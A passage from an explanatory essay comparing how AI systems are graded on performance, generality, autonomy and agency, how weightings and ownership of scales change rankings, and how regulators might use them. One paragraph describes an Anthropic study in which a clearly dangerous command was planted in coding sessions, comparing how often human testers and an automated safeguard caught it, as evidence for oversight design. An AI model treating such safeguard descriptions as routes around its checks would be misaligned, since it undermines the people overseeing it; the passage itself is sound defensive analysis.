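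The order of the two coding agents also depends on how coarse the grades are. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside address. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The asking agent can therefore do a few things that the unattended agent can't. A finer scale would put the asking agent ahead on agency, leaving only two pairs in a clear order.

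### Two weightings, two winners

The driverless taxi and the unattended agent have the same performance. The taxi has more autonomy, and the agent has more generality and agency. Multiplying each grade by a weight and adding the results puts either one first:

| Weights for performance, generality, autonomy, agency | Taxi | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 |
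| 1, 1, 3, 1 | 3 + 2 + 12 + 2 = 19 | 3 + 3 + 9 + 3 = 18 |

If autonomy has a weight of *w* and every other scale has a weight of 1, the taxi scores 7 + 4*w* and the agent scores 9 + 3*w*, so the taxi scores higher when *w* is more than 2. A company looking for software to take over many kinds of office work might choose a *w* below 2, while an insurer worried about accidents with no user in control might choose one above 2.

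Renumbering the grades can also change which system wins. If the top autonomy grade were numbered 6 instead of 4, the taxi would win the first comparison 13 to 12.

Some recent proposals state their weighting. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sorts AI systems into tiers that determine who may have access to them. A system's starting tier depends on its capability, and high autonomy counts toward a higher one. This applies to an agent that works for long periods with authority over outside actions, but not to one that carries out a plan with human checkpoints. By that rule, switching Claude Code to auto mode could move it up a tier.

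*Recursive Governance* (2026), a method for measuring the risk of a company's AI agents, scores autonomy from 1 to 5 and the worst harm an error could cause from 1 to 10. It also weighs each tool by how dangerous it is. The manager responsible for the business assigns the harm score, and the chief risk officer or a deputy must also sign it.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* justifies the push by arguing that autonomy multiplies the consequences of a mistake. Multiplication makes more sense than addition for the agent that does sums in the background, because adding grades would give it points for running unattended, whereas multiplying a harm of nearly zero by a large number still gives nearly zero.

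More autonomy doesn't always mean more danger. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. A scale that rates systems as safer when they ask a person for permission would have ranked these two arrangements in the wrong order. However, Anthropic sells the product, and people might be more careful with their own code than they were in a paid study.

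### Who writes the scales

The schemes also differ in who wrote them, what evidence assigns a level and who can change the definitions.

| Scheme | Written by | Written for | Evidence for a level | Who may revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of automation | University engineers | Researchers on human control of machines | Who chooses, approves and acts | Nobody in particular; two versions circulate |
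| Driving levels | SAE International's committee | Engineers and lawmakers | The manufacturer's design | The committee |
| Google DeepMind's grid | Researchers at an AI company | Researchers and policymakers | Comparison with skilled adults, on tests still to be chosen | Its authors |
| OpenAI's stages | OpenAI's leaders | Staff and investors | The company's own judgment | OpenAI |
| User roles for agents | University researchers | Developers of agents | What the user does, or an assisted evaluation | Its authors |
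| Research autonomy | A university scientist | Researchers | A record of what people and machines did | Its author |
| Safety thresholds | AI companies | Their own release decisions | Company tests and expert judgment | Each company |
| Time horizon | METR, a nonprofit | The public, companies and governments | Success on tasks that METR timed people doing | METR |

Aguilera Briones offers a framework for comparing definitions of AGI. It marks each definition low, partial or high on five criteria: whether independent testers could agree on the result, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it is clear about the role of autonomy, whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and whether people can still compare results after a revision. The framework does not combine these marks into a total score.

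| Definition | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than people at most cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten-ability score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The rule for ordering systems works here too. OpenAI's charter is above the popular definition in the first row, as Aguilera Briones notes. Google DeepMind's levels and the ten-ability score are both above the charter, but neither is above the other, because the levels are clearer about autonomy, while the score is easier to test and specifies its comparison group better. Nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same marks.

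A separate audit examines who controls the definition. It records who wrote it, who gains from the result, who decides that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. AI companies do badly on this audit. Google DeepMind has an interest in its own models' grades, and the audit found no outside check on those grades and no published procedure for revising the levels.

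Aguilera Briones adds that having an interest in a grade doesn't prove the grade is wrong. That interest may not always favor a higher grade. A company can gain from announcing AGI when it is raising money, and from denying it when regulators are watching. Google DeepMind has kept its own models at the bottom level for general AI, which does little to promote them.

The audit also shows that companies can fix some of these problems without fixing all of them. Both Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI publishes its reasons for changing its framework, while Anthropic keeps a public list of changes and says it aims to get outside reviews. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft included an expert panel, but the public couldn't read the whole contract or appeal.

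For a government, the right to revise a scale may matter most. If a law refers only to "level 3", whoever owns the scale can change what the law covers by redefining that level. Lawmakers can avoid this by naming a particular edition or writing the definition into the law.

### What a single ladder does well

A ladder is much easier to remember than a table with 24 grades, because most people can remember "level 4" but few could recall that a taxi is graded 3, 2, 4 and 2. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* adds that, with a ladder, people have to say which rung a system has reached instead of just calling it autonomous.

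Organizations can also tie rules to the levels of a ladder. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to sort the agents they build by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. A manager can look up an agent's level to find out which controls to apply, whereas a profile of four grades does not specify this by itself.

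A single ladder misleads least when the properties rise together. The chat model, the asking agent and the unattended agent come out in the same order whatever positive weights the properties are given, at least with grades this coarse. A company selling several products built on one model could therefore rank them on a single ladder and lose little information. Adding AlphaFold or a driverless taxi would make the order depend on the weights, because those systems are strong where the others are weak.

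A regulator deciding which systems a rule covers can also set a minimum for two properties at once. For example, a rule could require an activity log for any system that scores at least 3 for both autonomy and agency. Of the six systems, it would cover only the unattended coding agent. The asking agent has too little autonomy and the taxi has too little agency, though lawmakers would presumably regulate taxis separately. The regulator still has to choose the two minimums, but doesn't have to decide how much agency makes up for a lack of autonomy.
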